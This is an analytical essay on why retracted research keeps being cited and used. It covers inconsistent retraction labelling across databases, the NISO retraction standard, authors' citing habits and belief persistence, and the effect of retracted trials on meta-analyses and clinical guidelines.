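
Caitlin Bakker told Retraction Watch in *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024) that retractions were marked inconsistently even within a single database. One paper might have the warning in its title, another in its abstract and a third in a different field. A person may still notice the warning, but software that checks only one field will miss many retractions. After about eight years of work on the problem, Bakker had seen more interest in solving it but no meaningful improvement in what people find when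 they search.

### Why so few retractions appear in all four sources

Sebo and Sebo cite the finding that only 3% of retracted publications were consistently indexed across Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. The figure is correct, but it makes the databases look worse than they are. It comes from *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which combined the retraction lists of all four sources as they stood in April 2023. The combined list had 49,924 publications with DOIs that at least one source treated as retracted.

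A source may lack a flag for a paper because it failed to record the retraction or because it doesn't hold the paper at all. Scopus, for instance, can't flag an article from a journal it doesn't cover. The study's figures make it possible to separate these two cases:

| Situation | Publications | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| All four sources flag the publication | 1,593 | 3% |
| At least one source holds it but has no flag | 10,512 | 21% |
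| Every source that holds it flags it, but at least one doesn't hold it | 37,819 | 76% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two. By this calculation, differences in coverage explain about 78% of the cases where the four sources don't all flag a publication, and missing flags explain the other 22%. Schneider, Salami and others (2023) reported a higher number of missing flags in an earlier abstract, 14,743 or almost 30% of the list.

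The split is approximate. Retraction Watch collects retractions and similar notices, so it has no records of ordinary papers that could lack a flag. A retraction it missed would presumably count as a gap in coverage.

The list also contains many items that are not retracted papers. Schneider and colleagues examined 201 items from the list by hand and found that 115 were retracted publications, 59 were retraction notices and 27 were neither. Some databases had evidently flagged the notice as well as the paper, or instead of it. Part of the 21% may therefore be harmless disagreement about how to label notices.

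Scopus lacked flags for 32% of the flagged publications it held, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%. The Web of Science figure is far better than the one from Suelzer and colleagues' 2019 search. Web of Science may have improved, or the later study may have accepted signs of retraction that the earlier one did not count as labels.

Crossref's 7% is harder to believe, because five months later Crossref's own count included fewer than a third of known retractions. The two counts probably define a flag or coverage differently. If the study left out many unflagged Crossref records, differences in coverage explain less than the table suggests.

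*Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a later comparison of 11 databases, combined 85,392 items and found low agreement, although it compared databases only on the publications they covered. This also suggests that some retracted publications are missing their flags.

### Search results, exported references and saved copies

Many readers find papers through a search engine, which may take them straight to a PDF instead of the journal's page. If the PDF has no watermark, they see no sign of the retraction. Searches also return pages that the journal doesn't control. Schneider and colleagues (2021) describe a one-page summary, for family doctors, of the fraudulent trial of two blood pressure medicines. The summary appeared prominently in search results without mentioning the trial's retraction, even though the summary had itself been retracted.

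Library software can also obscure a retraction. Woods and Schneider describe a paper that other researchers were still citing 11 years after its retraction for falsified data. The notice was hard to find through database records and through the tools libraries use to link a reference to its full text.

The warning can also be lost when a researcher exports a reference from a database to a program such as EndNote, which stores references and formats bibliographies. The export includes the title but not a coloured box on the web page. Anyone who exports the rainfall paper's reference should therefore get a title that starts with "RETRACTED:", and the word will appear in the bibliography unless somebody deletes it. Suelzer and colleagues recommended this prefix for the same reason.

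Retraction warnings can get lost when researchers export references in bulk, according to a reader's comment under Retraction Watch's article on the Asemi trials. The reader was looking into 47 papers by Guilherme Malafaia that one Elsevier journal retracted in 2025. The warning was clear on the web pages, in the PDFs and in references downloaded one at a time. But when the reader exported all 47 together from Web of Science, the warning appeared only in the article-type field, and EndNote's retraction alert did not go off. This is one person's experience, but researchers who prepare large reviews routinely export references this way.

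Saved copies are the hardest to correct. A researcher who downloaded the rainfall paper in July 2021 has a PDF with no retraction notice, and nothing the journal did in November can change it. Some reference managers now check saved papers for retractions, but this doesn't help people who keep PDFs in an ordinary folder. Other copies are in university repositories and on preprint servers (which host manuscripts before formal publication), pirate sites and academic social networks.

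NISO asks both authors and publishers to consider telling repositories and preprint servers about a retraction. Relying on authors may work after an honest mistake, but an author who fabricated data has little reason to publicize the retraction.

### Opening the Retraction Watch data

Crossref, whose records much academic software already reads, bought the Retraction Watch Database, the fullest list of retractions. It first released the list as a separate file. According to the National Diet Library's *Crossref、Retraction Watchが提供する学術論文の撤回・訂正情報がAPIを通じて利用可能に* (2025), Crossref announced on 29 January 2025 that the data was available through its API, which other programs use to fetch its records.

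Retraction Watch gathers retractions from PubMed, publishers' websites and other places, and its staff check each entry by hand. Crossref's API labels each retraction as coming from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. Crossref says that software which already collects retractions from its records will pick up the Retraction Watch entries automatically. These entries fill much of the gap left by publishers who never registered their retractions. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, says it also displays Retraction Watch's reasons for each retraction alongside its own flags.

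Even after the merger, software could still confuse a retraction notice with the paper it retracts. In Crossref's announcement, the sample record for a retraction notice lists the same retraction twice. The publisher's entry gives the DOI of the retracted paper, but the Retraction Watch entry gives the DOI of the notice. This may be a slip in the sample, but software that used the Retraction Watch entry as written would mark the notice as retracted and might miss the paper.

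### The NISO standard and its uptake

The other main repair is NISO's standard, known as CREC, which dates from June 2024. It builds on file formats that publishers already use and gives each party particular tasks:

| Party | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Change the title, watermark the PDF, publish a free notice, link it to the paper and inform the databases that received the original |
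| Website host | Put the notice and the changed paper online at the same time, and send both to everyone who received the original |
| Database | Update the record, add the notice, link the two and show the warning in downloaded references |
| Author | Consider telling repositories and preprint servers that hold copies |

The standard also lists 23 pieces of metadata for a retracted paper and 20 for a notice, with eight on each list marked essential. The reason for the retraction is only recommended, partly because publishers may need a university's consent before disclosing findings of misconduct. Software that reads the metadata may therefore detect that a paper was retracted but not whether the authors fabricated or copied the data.

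Every part of the standard is voluntary. Databases should update their records "in a timely manner", but there is no fixed deadline. The standard encourages publishers to apply it to old retractions too, but notes that this may not be practical straight away.

There is little evidence that publishers have widely adopted the standard. NISO set up a standing committee in 2025 to maintain it, with members from organizations including Clarivate and the website host HighWire Press. In May 2026 the standard won a gold award from the Society for Scholarly Publishing, and NISO (2026) quotes its director, Todd Carpenter, hoping for "even wider adoption". Neither the committee nor the award shows how many publishers follow the standard. In November 2026 the National Academies were still calling for more timely and consistent notices.

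The main studies of missing labels all collected their data before the standard came out, so they can't show whether it works. The Malafaia retractions came after the standard, and the warning still got lost between Web of Science and EndNote. Elsevier, which published the papers, and Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, both had staff in the group that wrote the standard.

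## Why authors cite papers without checking them

Even a clearly marked retraction makes no difference if an author never looks at the mark, or sees it and cites the paper anyway. There are four main explanations for why authors cite retracted papers, and they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The author doesn't know about the retraction | Outsiders to a field cite its retracted papers more than specialists do, and telling authors stops most of them |
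| The author relies on surface cues, such as the journal's name, without reading the paper | Authors repeat each other's mistakes in references, and a warning on the paper itself does little |
| The author knows but still believes the finding | Telling authors changes their beliefs only partly |
| The author knows and has a reason to cite the paper | Citations favour papers with sound parts, and often mention the retraction unless the author would rather hide it |

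These explanations overlap. An author who copies a reference without opening the paper usually won't know about the retraction either. In one survey, 80.6% of authors said they had been unaware of the retraction. They may have read a copy that wasn't marked as retracted, or they may not have read the paper at all.

### Outsiders and prestigious journals

If authors cite retracted articles only because they missed the retraction, researchers from other fields should do so more often than specialists. Woo and Walsh (2024), in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, tested this with 2,123 retracted articles and 94,871 articles that cited them. Some articles cited more than one retracted article, so there were 103,245 citations in total. Woo and Walsh excluded self-citations and retracted articles with fewer than ten citations. About 38% of the citations came after the year of retraction.

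To measure the distance between fields, they ran each article's title and abstract through SPECTER, a language model that represents scientific papers as lists of 768 numbers. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and articles on similar subjects have arrows that point in similar directions. The field distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is zero when the arrows point the same way and close to one when the subjects have little in common. The average distance in the sample was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

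Papers tend to attract citations from more distant fields as they age, whether or not a journal retracts them. Woo and Walsh therefore compared citations to the same retracted article and adjusted for the article's age and the year of each citation. Citations that were one standard deviation more distant were 1.1 percentage points more likely to come after the retraction.

This fits with outsiders missing the news, but it doesn't show whether they had read the papers. To find out, Woo and Walsh looked at whether distance mattered more for articles in journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They considered three possibilities:

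- Authors read what they cite and use it to persuade. They should then be wary of a retracted paper from a famous journal, even in a distant field, because critics are likely to know about the retraction. Distance should matter less for prestigious journals.
- Authors read what they cite and mainly want to give credit. Distance should matter about equally for all journals.
- Authors rely on cues. When they don't know a field, they may trust a famous journal's name and skip the reading. Distance should matter more for prestigious journals.

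The results matched the third prediction. Increasing distance by one standard deviation added 0.8 percentage points for ordinary journals and 1.9 for journals with high impact factors.

The extra effect of prestige was larger among papers retracted for severe reasons, such as fabricated data, and was not statistically significant among the others. Few authors would knowingly build on invented data, so the effect is hard to explain by authors deliberately using the sound parts of retracted papers.

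Woo and Walsh also searched the text of 4,777 post-retraction citations and found that only 83, or 1.7%, used the word "retract", "retracted" or "retraction". Hsiao and Schneider's 5.4% came from a broader search. After retraction, authors cited the paper on its own less often (52% of the time, against 59% before) and in a string of references more often. Authors often use such strings to support general statements, which don't require close reading of any one paper.

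The effects are small, however. Even for prestigious journals, moving from one standard deviation below the average distance to one above it adds less than four percentage points to a base of 38%. The extra effect of prestige remained significant with a measure of distance based on journal subject categories, but not with one that compared the words in the articles.

Distance could also matter more for prestigious journals because of how news of retractions spreads, even if everyone had read the papers. When *Nature* retracts a paper, specialists in its field may hear within days and stop citing it, while outsiders hear nothing. News of a retraction in an obscure journal may reach hardly anyone in either group.

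The regressions also include only retracted papers. Articles in famous journals may spread to other fields faster as they age, and the adjustment for age assumes the same pattern for all journals. Comparing the retracted papers with similar unretracted ones would help rule out this explanation. The study makes citing by cue plausible but can't show what any author read.

### Copied references

John Budd, who has studied citations of retracted papers since the 1990s, suggested in Quartz's *researchers keep citing these retracted papers* that some authors may be copying references to retracted work from other papers. *Read before you cite!*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, had already introduced a way to estimate how common copying is in general, using misprints. These are more direct evidence of copying. If two papers give the same wrong page number for an article, one author probably copied the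 other, or both copied a third.

Their main example was a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. By late 2002 it had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. But there were only 45 different misprints, and the most popular one appeared 78 times. So 45 authors had introduced a new mistake and 151 had repeated an old one. If the 45 had all consulted the original paper, the share of citing authors who did so would be:

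45 ÷ 196 = 23%

An author who introduces a new misprint may also have copied the reference, but Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) show in *Theory of citing* that the estimate still holds. The 45 new misprints were repeated 151 times, an average of about 3.4 times each. A correct reference should spread by copying just as easily as a wrong one. So for every author who took the reference from the original, about 3.4 others copied it, directly or through a chain of papers. That is one author in 4.4, or 23%, the same as before. Correcting for new misprints introduced during copying gives 22%.

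The same calculation for 12 well-known physics papers gives between 11% and 58%. Simkin and Roychowdhury also ran simulations that account for each paper's limited number of citations. If the rate is the same for all 12 papers, their best estimate is 18%, with a 95% probability that it is below 34%. They conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of citations.

Critics raised several objections, which Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* takes up:

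- Authors repeat their own mistakes. Counting misprints that recur among papers with a shared author only once raises the estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%.
- Some misprints are easy to make, so two authors could make the same one independently. But for chance to explain the misprint that appeared 78 times, about 40% of everyone who made a mistake would have had to make that particular one.
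- The citation database introduced some of the errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 apparent misprints against the original articles and found that 16 of the references were correct. They treat this as tolerable noise, though they had no consistent way to correct for it.
- Copying a reference doesn't prove that the author hadn't read the paper.

The last and most serious objection is that an author could read a paper and then copy the reference from somebody else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they can't rigorously prove their case, but they consider it the simplest explanation. In a survey that Woo and Walsh cite, authors said they had thoroughly read about 75% of the papers they cited. People may exaggerate how much they read, but the misprints only show where they got the reference, not whether they read the paper.

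Even an author who has read a paper can miss its retraction by copying the reference. Someone who read an old PDF and copied the reference from a 2015 article never visited the journal's page or a database, where there might have been a warning.

The 70–90% figure for copying is probably too high for retracted papers. It comes from famous papers, which authors often see in other reference lists, whereas most retracted papers have few citations. Under the same model, authors are more likely to find a little-cited paper directly, and if a paper had ten citations, about four of the citing authors would have read it. The data are also more than 20 years old. Software has since made copying easier, but fewer authors now type page numbers by hand, so there are fewer misprints to reveal it.

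Authors also copy what other papers claim about a source. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of an article that distorted a quotation from a philosopher in three ways. Six of seven later papers that cited the article and used the same quotation repeated all three distortions. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) proposes studying this kind of copying on a larger scale by comparing citing sentences with the original findings instead of looking for misprints.

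### Belief after a correction

An author who learns about a retraction may still find it hard to discard the finding. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. People keep reasoning from information after they hear, and often accept, that it was wrong. Psychologists use "retraction" for any withdrawal of information, so most of their experiments don't involve journals.

In a classic experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that carelessly stored flammable liquids had caused it, and a later one corrected this. Participants then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes how such experiments compare people who read the correction with people who read only the original claim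 and people who never saw the claim. A correction usually reduces reliance on the claim, but often not to the level of people who never saw it.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* reports that a corrected claim can still affect people's reasoning when they demonstrably remember the correction, so forgetting is not the whole reason. The effect probably persists partly because people invent explanations for what they have read. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, these explanations become independent of the original claim and stay in memory after it is retracted. Asking people to write down reasons for a claim strengthens the effect, and asking them to explain an alternative weakens it. Scientists routinely write down such reasons when they propose a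 mechanism for a surprising result.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) examined when the problem arises. Its 435 participants read a fictitious report about dead fish near a waterworks. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Some participants learned before each statement whether its source was a reliable journalist or an unreliable blogger, while others learned only afterwards. After 45 minutes of other tasks, they all rated several statements, including one that the company should take responsibility.

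When participants knew about the sources in advance, a credible accuser made them blame the company more, and a credible correction made them blame it less. When they found out afterwards, credibility made no difference to their final judgements. Hey and colleagues conclude that people build a mental picture as they read and don't fully revise it when a correction arrives. This counts against the idea that the accusation keeps its influence purely because people fail to recall the correction. All the participants read both the accusation and the correction, so the experiment shows what strengthens or weakens that influence, but not how much of it remains compared with people who never read the accusation.

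If scientists react similarly, learning that an author was a fraud may do little to undo a belief they formed when that author seemed trustworthy. But people's reactions to a story about dead fish are weak evidence of how scientists respond to fraud.

People also seem to learn less when evidence is withdrawn than when they get new evidence, even on subjects that give them no reason to take sides. In *Learning versus Unlearning*, participants guessed what was in an urn from coloured balls drawn from it, and were sometimes told that an earlier draw had been meaningless. This changed their estimates about a third less than seeing a new ball that should have had the same effect.

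The size of the effect varies a lot. *Enhancing misinformation correction* reports that misinformation about a real issue influenced 58% of participants, and that 42% still showed its influence after the retraction. In an earlier study using an invented social theory, the figures were 85% and 68.5%. Most people already had opinions on the real issue, which may have made the misinformation less persuasive. *Did he or didn't he?* found only mixed evidence in three experiments that a withdrawn accusation, such as an affair, continued to affect people's impressions of a man.

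### Tests with retracted papers and with scientists

Tobias Greitemeyer tested the effect with a retracted paper, in an experiment that Zwaan (2014) describes in *The Undead Findings are Among Us*. The paper, by Lawrence Sanna, used fabricated data to report that being higher up, for example after riding an up escalator, made people more helpful. Two groups of psychology students read a summary of the study and a third group did not. All the students rated how likely the link between height and helpfulness was and wrote down their thoughts about it. One of the groups that had read the summary then learned that the data were invented and that there was no scientific evidence for the link.

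In the final ratings, the students who had learned of the fraud believed in the link less than those who hadn't, but more than those who had never read about the study. Students who had come up with more explanations for the link were also more likely to keep believing in it.

The evidence is weak, as Zwaan points out. The experiment included only 155 students, and the difference between those who learned of the fraud and those who never read about the study was barely significant (p = 0.045). A commenter under Zwaan's post calculated a Bayes factor of about 1, which means the data fit a real difference and no difference about equally well. The participants were also students who had read a summary. Researchers who read a whole paper might think of more explanations and hold the belief more firmly, or they might take a retraction more seriously.

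Another commenter suggests that a little remaining belief may be reasonable. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who invented data for many papers, said he made up only results that his field already expected, so readers may have other reasons to find such a result plausible. An experiment shows a failure of reasoning only if people believe the claim more than they would have without the paper.

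The largest test with scientists concerned failed replications, not retractions. McDiarmid (2021) asked 1,096 psychologists to judge several published effects before and after seeing the results of large attempts to repeat the studies. They changed their minds in the right direction and by about as much as they had predicted, but less than they should have according to a statistical model that assumed they trusted the new results. The study found no sign that personal investment in an effect made them more stubborn. This is encouraging, but a retraction only removes data, whereas a replication adds it, and the urn experiment suggests that people find it harder to adjust to removed data than to new data.

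How journals and authors respond to a discredited finding may matter too. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, report that what editors and the original authors do strongly affects whether the broader public keeps believing it.

### Knowing about the retraction and citing the paper anyway

Some authors must know that the papers they cite have been retracted. Zwaan once reviewed a manuscript that cited several of Stapel's retracted papers as support, after newspapers and blogs had covered the case extensively. It is hard to see how a social psychologist could have missed the scandal, although someone working from an old file or a copied reference list might not have connected the papers with it.

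An author may want to credit whoever first had an idea, or to use a part of the paper that the retraction didn't affect. Tang (2023), in *Some Insights into the Factors Influencing Continuous Citation of Retracted Scientific Papers*, counted how often authors citing five retracted papers from *Nature* and *Science* mentioned the retraction:

| Subject of the retracted paper | Main problem | Post-retraction citations | Citations mentioning retraction |
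|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing of blood stem cells | Unreliable data | 93 | 3 (3.2%) |
| Turning ordinary cells into stem cells with acid | Unreliable images and results | 96 | 29 (30.2%) |
| A gene in lung cancer | Wrong cell lines, manipulated images | 143 | 3 (2.1%) |
| Disorder and discrimination (Stapel) | Fabricated data | 31 | 12 (38.7%) |
| Microplastics and young fish | Fabricated data | 118 | 5 (4.2%) |

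The lung cancer paper is a good test of whether authors knowingly cite retracted work. According to its retraction notice, the cell lines in one experiment could not be the ones named in the paper, but repeating other experiments had revealed no further inconsistencies. An author could reasonably cite those other experiments, and would have good reason to explain that they still stood. Yet only three of the 143 citations mention the retraction, about as low a rate as for the fabricated microplastics study, so most of the citing authors probably didn't know about it. The two papers whose retractions were mentioned at high rates were both at the centre of notorious scandals. Many of their citations came from the humanities and social sciences, so some of the citing authors may have been writing about the scandals themselves.

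Authors may often cite a paper without judging its findings. Furman, Jensen and Murray examined later citations of 20 retracted papers. According to Clancy, most of the citing authors either seemed aware of the retraction or weren't building on the findings, for example because they cited the paper only to show that a topic was interesting. Bar-Ilan and Halevi found mostly positive citations, but an author can cite a paper positively without basing an argument on it.

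Self-interest is harder to assess. Authors may cite their own retracted work to defend it, as Wakefield did, or not mention a retraction that would weaken their case. Woo and Walsh excluded self-citations, so their results don't cover authors defending their own work.

### Which explanation carries most weight

Most post-retraction citations probably happen because authors don't know about the retraction. Most authors in the survey said they hadn't known, and few citing authors mention the retraction unless the case made headlines. Citations usually fall by half or more after a retraction, which suggests that many researchers stop citing a paper when they learn it was retracted. It's still unclear how much of the unawareness comes from bad labelling and how much from copying references or not reading. John Ioannidis similarly suggests, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa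 FAPESP, that some authors who cite disputed psychology studies don't know about the dispute.

It is well established from laboratory experiments using stories that people can keep believing information after it is corrected, but there is little evidence of how much this contributes to citations of retracted papers. Citation counts can't settle the question, because a researcher who still believes a retracted finding may drop the reference to avoid embarrassment and keep the claim, perhaps with a different source. The retracted paper would then lose a citation, just as it would if the researcher had stopped believing the finding.

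An experiment with working scientists could distinguish not knowing about a retraction from still believing the finding after learning of it. Researchers could randomly assign scientists to read a paper, to read it and later receive its retraction notice, or not to read it. Some weeks later, they could ask everyone how likely the finding is to be true. If belief among those who received the notice fell to the level of those who had never read the paper, the remaining problem would be getting the news to authors. If it stayed higher, even among scientists who remembered the notice, better notification alone would not be enough. The experiment should include both fabricated and plagiarised papers, because it may be sensible to keep believing a plagiarised result.

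An easier test could use existing papers. Some authors acknowledge a retraction in one article and later write about the same subject again. Reading the later articles would show whether they stopped making the retracted paper's claim when they stopped citing it.

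## How retracted findings pass into reviews, guidelines and news

A retracted finding can persist in papers that never cite the retracted paper. Suppose a trial reports that a supplement helps people with a lung disease, and a review article repeats the result and cites the trial. Another author later writes an article claiming that the supplement helps, and cites only the newer, broader review. If a journal then retracts the trial, a reader who checks the later article's references won't find the trial there, and the trial's citation count won't include that article. The article's link to the trial is a second-generation citation, meaning a citation to a paper that cited the retracted paper. Deleting every retracted paper from a collection of text, such as a language model's training data, would leave the article's claim in place.

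### The omega-3 trial

In 2005 the journal *Chest* published a trial by Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The paper reported that a diet rich in omega-3 fatty acids reduced patients' inflammation and let them exercise more. *Chest* retracted it in 2008, after Matsuyama's university found that he had falsified data. Woods and Schneider described the retraction notice as hard to reach through library databases.

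The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* describes how Jodi Schneider's team traced the trial's citations through the end of 2019. The team found 148 works that cited the trial directly and examined 112 that were published after the retraction. Only five of the 112 mentioned the retraction, and team members had written three of those five. Of the other 107, 44 described the trial's methods or results, which suggests that they used it as evidence rather than just mentioning it in passing.

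Unlike most retracted papers, this one gained citations, from seven in the two years before the retraction to 14 in the two years after. One likely reason is that it was only three years old when *Chest* retracted it, and citations usually still rise at that age. Another, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau, is that it was the first supposed randomised trial on a question with little earlier research. When Schneider's team published their study, nobody had yet completed a sound trial with the same aims, so an author who wanted to support the claim with a randomised trial had no other to cite.

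The 148 works together had 2,542 second-generation citations. The team couldn't read all of these, so they looked where the false finding was most likely to have spread, at citations of 35 works from 2010 to 2019 that described the trial's methods or results without mentioning the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider report that these 35 works had 161 citations, and that 23 of the citing works relied on information from the trial without citing it.

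Eighteen of the 23 had taken the information from a single 2012 review of omega-3 and airway diseases. The review discussed the trial at length and concluded that omega-3 was particularly beneficial in COPD. Researchers studying lung damage from dust then cited the review when they wrote that omega-3 might help people with COPD. Other works drew on different reviews. For example, a nutrition shop in Ireland recommended omega-3 to athletes partly because doctors sometimes give it to COPD patients.

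The team could read 152 of the 161 works, and the 23 are about 15% of those. That rate can't be applied to all 2,542, because the team picked the works where they expected to find the problem. They also classed the 23 only as possible cases. Some of the sentences are so general that they might be true whatever the trial found.

### A claim that stayed with its source

*Propagation of errors in citation networks* (Van der Vet and Nijveen, 2016) found no indirect spread in a similar search. It followed a December 2012 *Nature* paper which reported that blocking the protein SIRT2 prevents a form of cell death. *Nature* retracted the paper in February 2014, after other groups could not reproduce the result.

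By March 2015, 57 articles had cited the paper directly, and the network of direct and indirect citations contained 1,626 articles. The finding had a good chance of spreading, because 28 of the 57 were reviews and all but one of them presented it as fact. Only two of the 57 articles indicated that the result was in doubt. Van der Vet and Nijveen then searched the network for articles that dealt with both this family of proteins and this kind of cell death. They read all ten that cited the paper only indirectly and found no trace of the retracted result.

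They attribute this to the paper's fame, since anyone writing about the subject would have seen it in *Nature* and cited it directly. They speculate that a result in a minor journal spreads more slowly, but that readers are more likely to lose track of its source.

That may be right, but if the two cases can be compared at all, I would put more weight on who was writing. The ten articles were by biologists working close to the subject, while the works that picked up the omega-3 claim included a shop's website and a government bulletin from Nepal, and people outside a field depend on reviews. The two searches also differed in ways that affect the result. Van der Vet and Nijveen used a keyword search, which could have missed articles that mentioned the finding only in passing, and they stopped 13 months after the retraction, while Schneider's team had 11 years of citations.

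The retracted *Nature* finding may also be correct. Two later papers support it, both by researchers unconnected with the original study or the failed attempt to repeat it. If these papers are right, the reviews that repeated the retracted finding were spreading a true claim.

### How one trial can change a pooled result

Reviewers can also build a retracted trial's numbers into a new result. Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines several trials into one average and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Here is an invented example with four trials of a drug for high blood pressure:

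| Trial | Patients | Average fall in blood pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| B | 100 | −1 |
| C | 100 | −2 |
| D (fabricated) | 400 | 6 |

If each trial counts in proportion to its number of patients, the pooled result is:

(100 × 1 + 100 × (−1) + 100 × (−2) + 400 × 6) ÷ 700 = 3.1

Without trial D it becomes:

(100 × 1 + 100 × (−1) + 100 × (−2)) ÷ 300 = −0.7

If a trial with 100 patients has a standard error of 2 mmHg, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fit the data) runs from 1.7 to 4.6 mmHg with trial D and from −2.9 to 1.6 mmHg without it. Only the first interval excludes zero, so removing trial D makes the result statistically insignificant as well as reversing the direction of the estimated effect. The three genuine trials still leave open whether the drug raises blood pressure, lowers it or does neither.

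Removing one trial tends to change a bigger meta-analysis less. If trial D had only 100 patients and was pooled with 19 genuine trials of the same size, with the same average as A, B and C, removing D would move the result only from −0.3 to −0.7.

### Recalculating real meta-analyses

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test with real trials, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, known as VITALITY. They searched the works that cited 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the Retraction Watch Database and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of the trials. Only 312 of the trials (23.5%) appeared in these reviews, and the search found no meta-analysis that included the rest.

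In 523 of the 847 reviews, no trial had yet been retracted when the review came out, so the reviewers could not have known about the retractions. These reviews need correcting afterwards, and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, says publishers are responsible for telling readers when a study in a review is later retracted. The other 324 reviews (38%) came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

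Reviewers often miss retractions that predate their reviews. *What difference might retractions make?* (Fanelli, Wong and Moher, 2021) examined 156 meta-analyses that cited a study at least a year after its retraction. In 61 of them, the retracted study met the reviewers' other criteria for inclusion. Only 21 of the 61 left it out because of the retraction. Another 33 included it in their pooled analysis, and the remaining seven appear to have done the same.

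The 847 reviews in VITALITY contained 4,095 meta-analyses with retracted trials. Typically, one in six trials in a meta-analysis was retracted. Xu and colleagues first tried to reproduce each published result from the original data, and succeeded for 3,902. They then repeated the calculation without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of cases and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Both changed in 3.9%, and at least one changed in 20.6%.

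About 79% of the meta-analyses therefore kept both their direction and their significance. These percentages are adjusted because many of the meta-analyses share a trial or come from the same review. Without the adjustment, slightly more of them changed in at least one respect (866 of 3,902, or 22.2%).

A smaller study by Graña Possamai and colleagues, which the French research centre CRESS summarises, covered 50 reviews in the 25 leading general medical journals. It recalculated 166 meta-analyses and got broadly similar results:

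| What stayed the same without the retracted studies | Xu and colleagues | Graña Possamai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 91.6% | Not given |
| Statistical significance | 84.0% | 89% |
| Both direction and significance | 79.4% | Not given |
| Size of the effect, to within about half | 84.3% | 81% |
| New estimate lies inside the old confidence interval | Not given | 96% |

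The result in the last row is the most reassuring, but that test was also the easiest to pass. 19% of the estimates changed by half or more and only 4% fell outside the original intervals, so many of those intervals must have been wide. Graña Possamai and colleagues also checked the reviews' abstracts. In 68% of the reviews, the abstract gave a result that was wrong because of the retracted studies, but the correct figure would have meaningfully changed the clinical interpretation in only 14%.

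### How much of the change is distortion

Removing sound trials would also cause some of these changes, because a pooled result becomes less precise with less data, and one that was just significant may stop being so. A reader made this point in a letter published by The BMJ (2025) in response to VITALITY, and considered the changes in direction and size more worrying than the 16% change in significance. Changes in direction also need careful interpretation, because a small effect can cross zero without the change meaning much, as in the invented example.

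Even the 3.9% probably overstates how often the evidence reversed direction. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so nothing remained to recalculate. Xu and colleagues treat this as a special case of a changed result, and one of their examples of a substantially affected meta-analysis is of this kind. If they counted all 205 as substantially affected, these make up most of the 218 meta-analyses in that category. Losing all the evidence for a treatment is serious, but it doesn't show that the treatment has the opposite effect.

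Comparing trials retracted for different reasons should help to show whether removing a trial changes a meta-analysis because the trial distorted the result or only because less data remains. If fabricated numbers distort results, removing them should change more results than removing trials retracted for, say, plagiarism. Xu and colleagues report almost no difference. But their three percentages for trials without data problems, and all the confidence intervals, are identical to those they give for another subgroup, meta-analyses of treatment benefits. One set is probably a copying mistake, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

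Fanelli and colleagues did find the expected pattern in a smaller sample of 50 meta-analyses. Removing a retracted study lowered the pooled effect if the retraction was over its data or results, and raised it if the retraction was for other reasons. The differences were small, and the team concludes that the harm to knowledge is "contained".

The risk is highest when a meta-analysis includes few trials. In VITALITY, the odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of ten studies as for those of 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them. Doctors may therefore be more likely to be misled about a drug's safety than about whether it works.

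All these percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contain a retracted study, and few do. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) covers 200,000 life sciences reviews from 2013 to 2024. About 300 of them (0.15%) had included retracted articles from paper mills, which are only one kind of fraud. Cancer research was the most affected field.

Flawed trials that no journal has retracted may do more harm. In another letter to The BMJ, Alison Avenell, Mark Bolland and Andrew Grey give citation figures for 157 of the Asemi trials they had reported to journals. Systematic reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited the 22 retracted trials 289 times and the other 135 trials 1,989 times. If the three are right about the trials, a reviewer who excluded every retracted one could still include most of the flawed ones.

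### What reaches the guidelines

Clinical guidelines tell doctors how to treat a condition, and the committees that write them rely on systematic reviews. Xu and colleagues searched for guidelines that had used any of the 68 reviews containing the 218 substantially affected meta-analyses. They found 157 documents, including 89 clinical practice guidelines and 42 consensus statements. The rest were mostly position statements and practice bulletins.

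The estimate of about three guidelines for each contaminated review seems too high. Dividing 157 guideline documents by 68 reviews gives 2.3, although the average would be higher if some documents used more than one of the reviews. The 68 were also the worst affected of more than 800 reviews, so the figure doesn't describe a typical one.

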